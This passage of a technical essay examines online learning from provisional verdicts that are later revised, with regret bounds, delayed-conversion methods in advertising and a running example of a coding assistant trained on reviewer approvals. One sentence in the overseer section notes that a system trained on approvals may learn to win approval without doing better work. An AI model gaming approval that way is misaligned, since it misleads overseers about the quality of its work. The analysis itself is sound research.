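For the other part, at most d final verdicts are outstanding at any decision, and each leaves a sum wrong by at most ε. The actual learner's sums therefore differ from the ideal learner's by at most εd for each option. Now shift the sums gradually from the ideal values to the actual ones. During the shift, the learner's expected loss changes at a rate of η times the covariance between the errors in the sums and the current losses. The errors lie in an interval of width 2εd and the losses in one of width 1, and the covariance of two such quantities is at most a quarter of the product of the widths, or εd/2. So each decision costs at most ηεd/2 extra, and over T decisions

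Regret(T) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT(1/8 + εd/2)

The best η gives √((1 + 4εd) · T ln N / 2), which is of order √((1 + εd)T).

Waiting for the final verdict is the special case in which the provisional loss is 0 for every option. That loss can be wrong by as much as 1, so ε = 1 and the order becomes √((1 + d)T), the rate for plain delay. For T = 10,000 and d = 100, this is about 1,005, compared with about 332 when ε = 0.1.

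The constants make the comparison a little less favourable. Adding the same number to every option's sum does not change the probabilities, so a learner that waits behaves as if it had recorded 1/2 for every option, and 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2. For two options, 10,000 suggestions and a delay of 100, the full bound gives:

| Gap ε | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 132 |
| 0.1 | 377 |
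| 0.5 (the same as waiting) | 835 |
| 1 | 1,179 |

By this bound, provisional verdicts are worth using if they are never wrong by more than a half. If they can be completely wrong, the guarantee is worse than with no provisional verdicts, but only by a factor of about √2.

Whether the bound can be improved for small gaps is unknown, because Bar-On and Mansour's proof that it is optimal covers only large gaps, as with plain delay. The coin-toss construction for delayed verdicts gives a lower bound for small gaps. Suppose every provisional verdict is 1/2, and a coin toss for each block of d + 1 suggestions decides which option gets a final verdict of 1/2 + ε and which gets 1/2 − ε. The same calculation as before gives an unavoidable regret of about 0.8 × ε√((d + 1)T). For a gap of 0.1 and a delay of 100 this is about 80, so the best possible guarantee lies between 80 and 377.

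The bandit case is less settled. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Bar-On and Mansour obtain √(KT + Λ), where Λ adds up the gaps, each capped at 1, over all decisions and all verdicts outstanding at the time. For the coding assistant, a gap of 0.1 on both options makes this about 400, against about 1,010 for waiting. But the proof requires T to be at least 256Kd⁴, which for two options and a delay of 100 is about 51 billion suggestions. To cover shorter runs, they add a rule that ignores revisions to a verdict after a fixed time. With two options and 10,000 suggestions, that time is only two further suggestions, so the guarantee is of little use for corrections that take weeks.

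### Bias costs more than noise

The derivation assumed that all the outstanding errors point the same way. Bar-On and Mansour measure the total error in each sum, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the reviewer's verdicts are too high or too low by 0.1 at random, 100 outstanding errors add up to about 1, not 10, and the bound for the coding assistant falls from 377 to about 135. Under full information, errors that are equal for all options, such as those of a reviewer who is equally lenient with everything, do not harm the learner because they leave the differences between the sums unchanged.

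The earlier reviewer favours rewriting, because they miss three quarters of the faulty rewrites. Rewriting therefore has a provisional loss rate of 5% and a true rate of 20%, against 10% for patching. Suppose that the assistant receives verdicts on both options each time and that the developers correct every missed fault after 1,000 suggestions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the assistant always takes the option with the lower sum of losses.

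During the first four weeks, rewriting looks better, so the assistant always rewrites. After that, the sum for rewriting grows at the true rate but stays about 150 too low, because about 150 missed faults are outstanding at any time. Patching, which gains 0.1 per suggestion, catches up after about 1,500 suggestions. By then the assistant has produced about 150 more faults than if it had always patched.

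If the assistant had ignored the reviewer and waited for final verdicts, it would have chosen at random for the first 1,000 suggestions, causing about 50 extra faults, and then switched to patching. The provisional verdicts therefore made things worse here, although the reviewer was wrong about only 15% of rewrites. This does not contradict the regret bound, which is for the worst case. When losses are stable, waiting adds little regret. Provisional verdicts then help only if their bias towards the worse option is smaller than the true difference between the options. Here the bias was 0.15 and the difference was 0.10.

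### Hints about missing verdicts

Older research on optimistic online learning reaches the same update from a different starting point. Before acting, the learner receives a hint, which is a guess at the next loss. It adds the hint to its running sum of losses, chooses an action, and later replaces the hint with the actual loss. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) showed that delay is a special case, because a learner whose last d verdicts are missing behaves exactly like a learner without delay that received a particularly bad hint, one that cancels those d losses. This equivalence, like revision, relies on the learner's choice depending only on the sum of the losses and the hint.

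A good hint should therefore guess the missing losses as well as the next one. Each round's term in the bound depends on the distance between the hint and the total of all these losses. The term is at most half the square of that distance when the distance is small, and grows only in proportion to it when the distance is large, so a useless hint leaves the learner with the ordinary √(d + 1) penalty for delay at worst. The missing losses can also partly cancel in the total. If they are independent and average zero, their total is of order √d, while earlier bounds used d.

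Their application was forecasting temperature and rainfall two to six weeks ahead, where a forecaster issues several forecasts before learning whether the first was right. A typical evaluation year has only 26 forecasts. If two are always awaiting their outcomes, rotating between copies of the learner would require three copies, each learning from about nine outcomes, whereas a single learner with hints learns from all 26. On four forecasting tasks, their methods had low regret compared with the best individual forecasting models.

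*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the correction explicitly. It studies two players who repeatedly play a zero-sum game and learn the results of their moves late. A lemma at the start of the analysis rearranges the regret by when feedback arrives. In each round, the learner takes in the hint for the next round plus, for every loss that has just arrived, that loss minus the hint it used earlier. This is the revision rule, with the hint in place of the provisional verdict. Another term in the lemma multiplies each correction by the distance the learner has moved since the action it concerns. A late correction therefore adds much to the regret only if the hint was poor and the learner has changed its behaviour in the meantime.

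Their learner uses a form of mirror descent, which does not keep running sums. To handle late corrections, it also remembers its past positions that still await feedback, and each update pulls it towards several of them at once. Ignoring constants, its regret against any opponent is at most √(T + D), where T is the number of rounds and D is the total delay. For 10,000 rounds with a delay of 100 each, that is about 1,005. If both players use the method, the bound falls to about the largest number of outstanding verdicts plus one, or 101, and does not grow with the length of the game. Old feedback is then a good guide to new feedback, because the opponent's behaviour changes slowly.

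A hint comes before the action and can improve it, but a provisional verdict comes only after the assistant has made its suggestion. The bound for provisional verdicts is therefore still √T when the gap is zero. A perfect reviewer removes the delay but not the regret that learning involves even without delay, whereas a perfect hint would remove nearly all the regret.

### Signals the learner must interpret

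So far the early feedback has been a verdict on the same scale as the final one, but often it is only a sign of what the final verdict will be. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) gives the example of an online bookshop that sees at once whether a user downloads a recommended book, but learns only much later whether the user reads it. A book's popularity may change from week to week, while the chance that someone who has downloaded it will read it stays the same.

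If the popularity of the books changes completely every d decisions, a learner without the early signal can learn nothing, as in the coin-toss construction. The method of Vernade and colleagues uses only recent data to estimate how often each recommendation leads to a download, since that data arrives without delay. It uses all past data to estimate how often a download leads to reading, since that data arrives late but does not go out of date. In the method's regret bound, the delay d adds only a term of about S × d, where S is the number of possible signals.

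Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, asked when signals of this kind reduce regret. In their model, the learner takes one of K options, sees one of S signals immediately, and sees the loss d rounds later. The loss depends on the option only through the signal. Either link, from option to signal or from signal to loss, may be random with fixed probabilities or set by an adversary. Only the link from signal to loss turns out to matter:

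| Link from signal to final loss | Best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | √((K + min(S, d))T) |
| Set by an adversary | √((K + d)T) |

With an adversarial link between signals and losses, the rate is the same as with no signals. In the proof, one option always produces one signal and all the others produce a second, so the signal gives the learner no information beyond its own choice. The adversary then sets the loss of each signal round by round, and the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with delay.

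When the link between signals and final losses is fixed, the learner can estimate the loss each signal predicts and act on it at once. MetaBIO stores the final losses that follow each signal. After it has d losses for a signal, where d is the delay, it passes an estimate of that signal's average loss to a standard delayed-feedback algorithm as soon as the signal appears. Until then it waits for the actual loss. With a constant delay and S possible signals, the total delay that algorithm faces is at most 2Sd². For four signals and a delay of 100, that is 80,000, compared with 1,000,000 for a learner that ignores the signals.

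In the coding assistant example above, no approved patch is faulty, but about 16% of approved rewrites are. If the verdict alone is the signal, the loss depends on the option as well as the signal, which violates the model's assumptions. Treating each pair of option and verdict as its own signal solves this and gives four signals. With a delay of 100, the rates in the table are then about 245 with the signals and 1,010 without.

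These rates apply to long runs. Esposito and colleagues also prove that, when the link between signals and losses is fixed but an adversary controls which signals appear, regret can be at least of order √S × (d + 1), unless the plain delay penalty is smaller. The learner must wait to see the losses behind each signal, and it makes d more decisions during each wait. With four signals and a four-week delay of 1,000 suggestions, this term is about 2,000. For a run of 10,000 suggestions, their upper bound is then about 2,340, ignoring constants. The bound without signals is about 3,300, so most of the long-run advantage of signals is lost.

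More signals also make the method slower, because it has to learn what each one means. The second method, MetaAdaBIO, runs the ordinary delayed learner until the total delay is large compared with S × T, and only then starts using the signals. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) bounds the regret of a Bayesian learner in two extreme cases. Uninformative early feedback leaves the learner with the full delay, while perfect early feedback removes the delay.

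### Five simulations

Esposito and colleagues tested the methods in simulations of 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs. They compared MetaBIO with UCB1, the method of Vernade and colleagues, and DAda-Exp3, a learner for delayed feedback that ignores signals and that MetaBIO also uses internally.

The first simulation had four options and three signals, and the signals had average losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The best option usually produced the best signal, so its average loss was 0.28, while the other options averaged between 0.34 and 0.38. The delays were 50, 100 or 200 rounds, or varied at random around 50. MetaBIO had much lower regret than DAda-Exp3 in every case.

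In the second experiment, the link from options to signals switched back and forth between two settings at longer and longer intervals. Nearly every option led to a bad signal in one setting and to the good one in the other, but the same option was 6 percentage points better than the rest throughout. This is hard for a method that assumes stable probabilities, because an option's record depends mostly on when the learner tried it. MetaBIO did better than both UCB1 and the method of Vernade and colleagues.

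The third simulation varied the number of signals, with eight options and a delay of 100. MetaBIO's advantage over DAda-Exp3 shrank as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12. Since 12 is far below the delay, the advantage shrank well before the point where in theory it must vanish.

The last two simulations tested MetaAdaBIO. With three signals and a delay of 20, it first performed like DAda-Exp3, then switched and soon matched MetaBIO. The researchers lowered the switching threshold for this test to make the switch clearly visible. With the threshold from their proof, the method would not have switched within the 10,000 rounds, because the total delay of 200,000 is too small. With 14 signals and a delay of 4, MetaAdaBIO never switched and performed like DAda-Exp3, while MetaBIO did worse than both.

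In all five simulations, the average loss associated with each signal stayed constant. The simulations support the claim that signals help when the link between signal and loss is stable, but they do not test how MetaBIO performs when that link changes.

### Overseers whose errors follow no pattern

For an overseer's early verdicts, the link from signal to loss is how often approved work later turns out to be faulty. If approved rewrites fail at a steady rate of 16% all year, the training software can learn this rate from the final verdicts and record a loss of 0.16 instead of 0 for each approved rewrite, then replace it with the actual outcome later.

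Recording the average instead of 0 replaces a bias with much smaller noise. With a delay of 1,000 suggestions, recording 0 leaves the sum for rewriting about 150 too low. Recording the average leaves an error of about 11 in either direction, because faults, which are above the average, and successes, which are below it, mostly cancel. The software cannot estimate the average until final verdicts start to arrive, so this does not help in the first four weeks of a new system, but it helps later if a change in the codebase makes rewriting better or worse while the reviewer's habits stay the same.

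If the failure rate of approved rewrites is 5% in March, 40% in May and 10% in July, the past average is a poor guide to the current rate. Reviewers may be busier in some months, or developers may ask for kinds of change that reviewers find harder to judge. Training can also shift the rate, because a system that learns from approvals may come to produce work that wins approval without being better, which makes approval weaker evidence of quality. Esposito and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method can learn anything useful from the early verdicts that the final ones don't provide.

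MetaBIO would be a risky choice for such an overseer. Once it has passed on the estimated average for a suggestion, it never replaces it with the actual loss, so any error from an outdated average is permanent. A learner that revises every verdict does not need a stable link between provisional and final verdicts. Its regret depends only on the size of the gaps between them while the final verdicts are outstanding, even if an adversary chose the gaps. Neither analysis covers a link that shifts in response to the learner's actions, since both assume an adversary that fixes its choices in advance.

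### Errors that nobody revises

All of this assumes that a final verdict eventually replaces each provisional one. When some final verdicts never arrive, the errors stay in the sums and can add to the regret. Bar-On and Mansour show that if the true losses never appear, a bandit learner's regret is at most of order √(KT) + C, up to logarithmic factors, where C is the sum over all rounds of the largest error in the recorded losses. If every record remains wrong by up to 0.01, C can reach 100 over 10,000 suggestions. If every record remains wrong by 0.1, C can reach 1,000, and a longer run will not bring down the average per suggestion.

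This is again a worst case, and a stable problem can tolerate some unrevised errors. If developers in the coding example trace only a share of the missed faults back to their cause, the recorded loss of rewriting settles between 5% and 20%. Patching, at 10%, looks better in the end only if they trace more than a third. With the same simplifying assumptions as before, and each correction taking four weeks, the results are:

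| Share of missed faults traced | Suggestions before the assistant switches to patching | Extra faults over 10,000 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 150 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 40% | 6,000 | 600 |
| One third or less | never | 1,000 |

Just above the threshold, the assistant does switch in the end, but more than half the run has gone by then.

The direction of revisions matters as well as their number. A fault in approved code may come to light, but rejected code never runs, so a wrong rejection is never corrected. Suppose the reviewer also rejects 12% of sound patches. The recorded loss of patching then stays at about 21%. Even if developers trace every fault in approved code, the recorded loss of rewriting reaches only 20%, so the assistant would permanently favor rewriting, although it produces twice as many faults. One remedy is to obtain the true outcome for a random sample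 of cases and give those corrections extra weight, as Lee and Kosorok (2026) do in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*. Here, that would mean testing some rejected patches.

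## Online advertising: sales first recorded as non-sales

Advertising platforms have trained models on provisional labels for over a decade, because they cannot wait to find out whether each click led to a sale. Many advertisers pay only when a user takes a specific action, such as buying a product or adding it to a cart. To price an ad slot, the platform combines the advertiser's bid with a predicted conversion rate, the probability that a click leads to that action. If the prediction is half the true rate, the platform values the ad at half its worth.

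When a user clicks an ad, the software records a provisional verdict of "no sale" and changes it if a purchase arrives. The verdict becomes final when the purchase arrives or when the attribution window ends, after which the platform no longer credits purchases to the click. In this section, as in the advertising papers, a sale counts as 1 and a non-sale as 0, the reverse of the losses used so far.

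### How long to wait

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, measured how quickly sales follow clicks in two sets of records. One comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, and the other is the advertising company Criteo's public log, which most papers in this field use as a test.

| Time since the click | Share of eventual sales recorded, Taobao | Share of eventual sales recorded, Criteo |
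|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 42% |
| 12 hours | 74% | 56% |
| 1 day | 78% | 61% |
| 3 days | 85% | 71% |
| 7 days | 91% | 81% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

A platform that waits a day before training on Criteo's clicks still records 39% of the eventual sales as non-sales. Waiting a week cuts this to 19%, but the model then has no data from the past week, when advertisers may have started new campaigns and users may have changed their habits. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), Ktena, Myana and colleagues studied Twitter's video advertisements, where the delayed event was a click rather than a purchase. They report that delaying model updates by even five minutes could be very damaging.

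Suppose 100 similar clicks eventually lead to 10 sales, 4 of them within half an hour and 6 later. The true conversion rate is 10%. A platform that waits half an hour and never revises its records counts 4 sales and 96 non-sales, and its model learns a rate of 4%.

### Modelling the delay

Olivier Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, treated a click without a sale as undecided. His method trains two models together. One predicts p, the probability that the click ever leads to a sale, and the other predicts λ, the rate at which sales arrive among users who will buy. Both depend on the features of the click. If delays follow an exponential distribution, the probabilities of the two possible observations are:

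- a sale after a delay d: p · λ · exp(−λd)
- no sale yet after a time e: 1 − p + p · exp(−λe)

The second line adds the probability that the user will never buy to the probability that the user will buy later. Training adjusts both models to make the observed records as probable as possible. For a click one second old, the second line is close to 1 whatever p is, so the missing sale has almost no effect on the model. For a very old click, it is close to 1 − p, so training treats the click as a full non-sale. In the example, a click that has produced no sale after half an hour still has a 6/96, or 6.25%, chance of producing one. Once training ends, the platform discards the delay model and uses only p.

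The exponential assumption fits the data poorly. If delays were exponential and 42% of sales arrived in the first half hour, practically all of them would arrive within 12 hours, but 44% of Criteo's sales came later than that. Letting λ vary with the features of the click can account for part of the long tail, but Chen and colleagues found it hard to get the method to converge on Taobao's data. Ktena and colleagues found that, with a simple model on Criteo's log, it did about as well as ordinary training. With a neural network on Twitter's data, it beat ordinary training but did worse than the methods described next.

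### Entering the click twice

Ktena and colleagues trained on each advertisement as a negative example as soon as it was shown. If the user later responded, they entered the same example again with a positive label. Training doesn't have to wait for the user's response, and the software doesn't need to store repeated snapshots of undecided cases.

In the sales example, the stream contains 100 non-sales and 10 sales, so the model learns a rate of 10/110, or 9.1%. In general, it learns p/(1 + p), where p is the true conversion rate. The bias is small when sales are rare and grows with the conversion rate. At Criteo's average of about 23%, the model would learn about 18%.

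Importance weighting removes this bias. Each record gets a weight equal to its label's true share divided by that label's share of the stream:

- weight of a sale: p ÷ [p/(1 + p)] = 1 + p
- weight of a non-sale: (1 − p) ÷ [1/(1 + p)] = (1 − p)(1 + p)

In the example, the weights are 1.1 for sales and 0.99 for non-sales, so the sales count for 11 and the non-sales for 99. The weighted share of sales is 11/110, or exactly 10%.

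The formulas use p, which is what the model is trying to learn, so the software substitutes the model's current prediction f and treats the weight as a constant in each update. Ktena and colleagues prove that the slope of the average loss with respect to f still has the same sign as f − p, so training raises a prediction that is too low and lowers one that is too high. Their proof averages over the whole stream and ignores the order of the records, but, as they acknowledge, the updates from false negatives always come before the updates that correct them.

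Calibration instead leaves training unchanged and corrects the prediction afterwards. If the model has learned a biased rate b, the true rate is b/(1 − b). In the example, b is 0.0909, so the true rate is 0.0909/0.9091 = 0.1.

Ktena and colleagues also tried an update that resembles revising a running sum. When the user responds, the software applies the loss for a positive example and subtracts the loss for the earlier negative one. In the example, this leaves 10 sales and 90 non-sales without weighting the examples. However, the combined loss for a sale has no lower limit, so a flexible network can keep reducing it by pushing its prediction toward 1. The subtraction also uses the network's current weights instead of those it had when it learned the wrong label, so it does not exactly undo the earlier update.

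The live test on Twitter lasted a week, and each version served 1% of the traffic. Compared with a network trained on the same kind of stream without correction, importance weighting raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% and calibration raised it by 54%. The subtraction method was 37% ahead when it diverged after two days. These gains are large partly because the comparison model did not correct for false negatives. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets, and each version learned mostly from traffic that the existing production model had generated.

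### A short wait, then weights

*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* combines waiting with re-entry in a method called ES-DFM, which waits for a short window, often 15 to 60 minutes, before labeling a click. If the purchase happens within the window, the click enters the training stream once, labeled as a sale. If the purchase happens later, the click enters first as a non-sale and again as a sale at the time of purchase.

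Let r be the probability that a click leads to a sale after the window closes. For each click the stream contains 1 + r records on average, and the weights become:

- weight of a sale: 1 + r
- weight of a non-sale: (1 − p)(1 + r)/(1 − p + r)

A separate model estimates r from past clicks.

Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Real Negatives Matter* that these streams still distort the mix of clicks. Clicks that lead to late sales appear twice and all others once, so late buyers are overrepresented. Their method, DEFER, enters every click a second time with its final label, including clicks that never led to a sale, so each click appears exactly twice and the mix is correct. The weights are p/(p − r/2) for sales and (1 − p)/(1 − p + r/2) for non-sales.

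For the 100 clicks, p is 0.10 and r is 0.06:

| Method | Sales in the stream | Non-sales in the stream | Rate without weights | Weight of a sale | Weight of a non-sale | Rate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait, no revision | 4 | 96 | 4.0% | none | none | 4.0% |
| No wait, sales re-entered | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 1.10 | 0.990 | 10% |
| Short wait, late sales re-entered (ES-DFM) | 10 | 96 | 9.4% | 1.06 | 0.994 | 10% |
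| Short wait, every click re-entered (DEFER) | 14 | 186 | 7.0% | 1.43 | 0.968 | 10% |

DEFER depends more on its estimate of r than ES-DFM does. DEFER enters on-time labels twice, as well as late ones, which halves the influence of each corrected label, and the weights have to compensate. If the delay model expects 3 late sales instead of 6, the weights above imply that ES-DFM settles at 9.7% and DEFER at 8.5%. This comparison is not in the papers.

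### How much the corrections gained

Gu and colleagues replayed two logs of ad clicks hour by hour, training on one hour and testing on the next. The Criteo log has more than 15 million clicks over 60 days, and the Taobao log has about 116 million clicks sampled from 30 days of traffic. AUC measures how often a model ranks a click that led to a sale above one that did not. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model that never updates after its initial training, and 100% is the score of one that updates on the true final labels without delay.

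| Method | Criteo | Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| Short wait, no revision | −24% | 68% |
| Short wait, late sales re-entered, no weights | 77% | 76% |
| No wait, sales re-entered, with weights | 77% | 78% |
| ES-DFM | 84% | 81% |
| DEFER | 90% | 88% |

On Criteo's log, updating on unrevised labels was worse than not updating. Only 35% of Criteo's sales arrive within the 15-minute window, compared with about 55% of Taobao's. Most of the improvement on Criteo came from re-entering late sales, and weighting added a smaller amount. However, AUC understates the value of weighting because it depends only on the order of the predictions, while advertising auctions also require accurate probabilities. By log loss, which penalises wrong probabilities, re-entry without weights closed 88% of the gap on Criteo and DEFER closed 97%.

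Calibration was less reliable. Compared with leaving the predictions alone, it improved the log loss on Taobao but worsened it on Criteo. It cannot change the AUC, because it preserves the order of the predictions.

In a live test on two parts of Alibaba's advertising system, DEFER raised the conversion rate by 8.5%. Adding a product to the cart counted as a sale, and the attribution window was one day. The comparison was with the pre-trained model, so the gain combines the effects of fresh data and corrected labels. Gu and colleagues also report a 6% gain in a live test with a seven-day window, but with a different method, trained offline.

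DEFER's advantage over ES-DFM depends on how long the final label takes to arrive. When Chen and colleagues reran the comparison on Criteo with a one-day attribution window, DEFER closed 94% of the gap and ES-DFM 92%. With the full 30-day window, DEFER closed 39% and ES-DFM 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the confirmed non-sales, which enter the stream a month after the click, pull the model towards old conditions. Gu and colleagues had avoided this by treating a click as a confirmed non-sale sooner, and DEFER did best on Criteo when they did so after three days.

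### Correcting the label

Other methods change a record's label, usually to a fraction between a sale and a non-sale, instead of its importance weight. Chen and colleagues argue that the earlier weights treat a false non-sale as a real one. They divide records into four kinds: on-time sales, late sales, real non-sales and false non-sales. An additional model estimates the probability that a recorded non-sale is false, and each non-sale then counts partly as a sale.

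In the worked example, Chen and colleagues' weights and the ES-DFM weights both give exactly 10%, so the ES-DFM weights are not biased when the estimates behind them are accurate. The finer division may help more when those estimates are rough. On Criteo with the 30-day window, the finer division closed 52% of the gap, against 46% for ES-DFM. On Taobao's data, a version with separate predictions for on-time and late sales closed 66%, against 52%. In a live test, the same version raised the conversion rate by 2.28%, but Chen and colleagues do not name the system they compared it with.

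*Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption* (Yasui and Kato, 2022) uses older clicks to correct newer ones. For a click older than the attribution window, the platform knows both the final label and the label it had at any earlier age, so it can find the clicks that were labeled non-sales and later became sales. The method trains on all current labels, then adds the loss for a sale and subtracts the loss for a non-sale on these older clicks, in proportion to how common they are. In the example, this changes the 4 sales and 96 non-sales to 10 and 90. The revision rule is the same as in the previous section, except that the corrections come from similar clicks in the past.

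The subtraction causes the same instability as in Ktena and colleagues' experiment, so Yasui and Kato add a limit that stops the loss for non-sales from becoming negative. Wang, Sun and colleagues later tested the version with this limit in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023). Its AUC on Criteo was 0.69, compared with 0.82 for a network trained on uncorrected labels. They attribute the low AUC to the method's need to process the whole training set for each update.

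Wang and colleagues' own method, ULC, is for platforms that retrain daily or weekly on all their data. A correction model estimates w, the probability that a click without a sale will still lead to one, given its features and its age. Each such click then counts as w of a sale and 1 − w of a non-sale:

loss = −[v log f + (1 − v) w log f + (1 − v)(1 − w) log(1 − f)]

Here v is the recorded label and f is the predicted conversion rate. In the example, each of the 96 recorded non-sales has a w of 0.0625, so together they count as 6 sales and 90 non-sales. If w is accurate, the expected loss is the same as with the true labels.

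To train the correction model, Wang and colleagues pretend that data collection ended earlier, say a week ago. They take the clicks that had not led to a sale by that date and check which ones led to one during the following week. A shorter interval misses more late sales, but a longer one leaves the correction model with older data. On Criteo the best interval was about a week. The correction model is least accurate for the longest delays, where accuracy matters most. Its AUC for detecting false non-sales fell from 0.87 for the fifth with the shortest delays to 0.78 for the fifth with the longest.

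ULC was tested on logged data, not live traffic. One log covered 23 days of Criteo data, with about 6.4 million clicks. The other was a private log of about 2.4 million clicks on game advertisements, of which only 0.5% led to a payment. The Criteo tests compared ULC with three earlier methods, including Chapelle's, on four network designs. On average, ULC closed 78% of the gap in AUC and 83% of the gap in log loss between training on uncorrected labels and training on the true ones. The best earlier method, which reweights records, closed about 48% of the AUC gap. ULC also beat the two strongest earlier methods on the game data.

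In one experiment, training the main model and the correction model together sharply reduced performance, because the correction model was inaccurate early on and its errors misdirected the main model's training.

### Refunds, and traffic that changes

Two papers from 2026 address cases where the earlier assumptions fail. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) predict whether a user will buy a product and keep it. A record may start as a non-sale, become a sale two days later, and return to a non-sale after a refund. If 3 of the 10 sales in the example end in refunds, the correct rate is 7%, but a method that only adds late sales would settle at 10%.

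TESLA predicts the conversion rate and the refund rate separately, with a waiting window and a set of weights for each, then multiplies the conversion rate by one minus the refund rate. In a preliminary test on Taobao data, a simple model that directly predicted kept sales, meaning those not refunded, overestimated them by about 24%, while one that predicted conversions and refunds separately overestimated them by about 4%. On the same data, TESLA closed 12.41 percentage points more of the AUC gap than the strongest earlier method. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends the problem from whether a user buys to how much the purchases are worth.

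*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes in traffic. Late sales entering the stream today come from earlier clicks, perhaps made when traffic was lighter. Suppose the number of clicks in the example doubles to 200. At first the stream contains 8 on-time sales, 192 non-sales and only 6 late sales from the earlier, smaller group. With the ES-DFM weights, the model drifts towards 7.2%, although users are as likely to buy as before. This figure is calculated from the weights and is not a result in the paper.

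TWICE trains the conversion model only on whether a sale has arrived by a fixed age. In the example, this on-time rate is 4%, which is the true rate of 10% multiplied by the 40% of sales that arrive on time. Late sales train only the delay model. Because busy periods produce more late sales than quiet ones, the method adjusts for the expected number of sales from each period's clicks. When traffic doubles, the on-time rate remains 4%, so the estimate stays at 10% as long as the delay pattern is stable.

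The conversion model is therefore never trained to treat an undecided click as a non-sale, so there is no wrong label to revise. In a live test on the advertising system of Kwai, a video app, the method raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and the company then applied it to all traffic. Li and colleagues do not claim the delay estimates are unbiased. The method requires that buyers with similar features share a stable delay pattern and that the expected sales be accurate on average.

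### Why advertising is an easy case

The final label in advertising is objective because the shop records each purchase, although crediting a purchase to a particular click is a convention. In Gu and colleagues' Taobao data, for example, the credit goes to the last click within seven days. For an overseer of AI outputs, a crash in the code is nearly as objective, but the final verdict on a piece of advice or an essay may be only a second opinion.

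If refunds are ignored, errors in the sales data also run in only one direction. A recorded sale is certain, so the platform needs to estimate only how often a non-sale will later become a sale. Reviewers can both approve faulty work and reject sound work, so their judgments require two error rates. Luo and colleagues could estimate both rates for advertising because the platform records every refund as well as every purchase. An overseer of code has no comparable record of wrong rejections.

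When the attribution window closes, a click with no recorded sale is a non-sale by definition. Software faults have no such cutoff, but an overseer could choose one, such as four weeks, and accept some errors. DEFER's results on Criteo are encouraging for this approach, since it did best when it treated clicks with no sale after three days as confirmed non-sales, although 29% of sales arrive later.

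Accepted code resembles advertising fairly closely. "No fault yet" is like "no sale yet", the label can only change from "no fault" to "fault", and the training software could re-enter the suggestion when a fault appears. But an advertising platform can match each purchase to a click, whereas the company records discussed earlier could not be used to match bug fixes to the changes they repaired.

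## Correcting a neural network that has learned a wrong verdict

A learner that acts only on running sums recovers exactly once the software replaces a wrong verdict, but a neural network keeps no such sums. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which developers train by gradient descent. For each verdict, the software calculates the small change to the weights that would most reduce the error on that example, then makes that change. Because the size and direction of each change depend on the current weights, a wrong verdict also affects every later change, and a correction that arrives weeks later acts on different weights.

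### One weight and one wrong label

The effect already appears in logistic regression, a model that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Suppose the coding assistant uses one to estimate the probability that a rewrite is sound. Its only feature always equals 1, so it has a single weight, w, and its estimate is

σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

Let the label y be 1 for a sound rewrite and 0 for a faulty one. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slope of the loss is σ(w) − y, and a step of size 1 gives

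new w = w − (σ(w) − y)

The weight starts at 0, where the estimate is 50%. A hurried reviewer marks a sound rewrite as faulty, so y is 0 and the weight moves to −0.5, which lowers the estimate to 38%. Later a specialist overrules the reviewer, and the software trains on the same rewrite with y = 1. The error is now 1 − 0.378 = 0.622, so the weight rises to about 0.12 and the estimate to 53%. With the right label at the start, the weight would have gone from 0 to 0.5 and the estimate to 62%.

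The correcting step is larger than the wrong one, 0.62 against 0.5, but it would have to be 1 to cancel the wrong step and then take the right one, each of which is 0.5. In effect, the model has learned from one faulty rewrite and one sound one, when there was only a single sound rewrite. The result also depends on the order of the labels. If the right label had come first, the weight would have ended at −0.12, whereas a running sum would be the same in either order.

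The software could instead reverse the mistake. In this model the slopes for the two labels differ by exactly 1 at every weight, so adding 1 to the weight swaps the label, and −0.5 becomes 0.5. That is exact only if no other verdict has arrived in between. Suppose reviewers correctly mark some further rewrites as sound before the correction comes:

| Later verdicts before the correction | Weight if the first label had been right | Weight with no correction | Weight after training on the corrected label | Weight after reversal (adding 1) |
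|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 1.95 |

These figures come from the formula, not from a paper. The uncorrected weight catches up by itself, because a model that is further off makes larger errors on correct labels and so takes larger steps. After three later verdicts, the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.46. Reversal then adds the full 1, overshooting by 0.54, which is worse than no correction. Training on the corrected label leaves a gap of 0.18.

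A single weight is easy to correct because it has one best value, and correct labels pull it towards that value from any starting point. In a network with many layers, many settings of the weights fit the same data, and the path of training influences which one the network reaches. As with Ktena and colleagues' subtraction method, the software cannot recompute the old step without the old weights. Large networks can also memorise single examples. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subtract the Corruption* that a network can fit randomly wrong labels only by memorising them one by one, since the errors have no pattern in common. Correct labels on other examples may then do little to correct these memorised errors.

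### Data that the misled model generated

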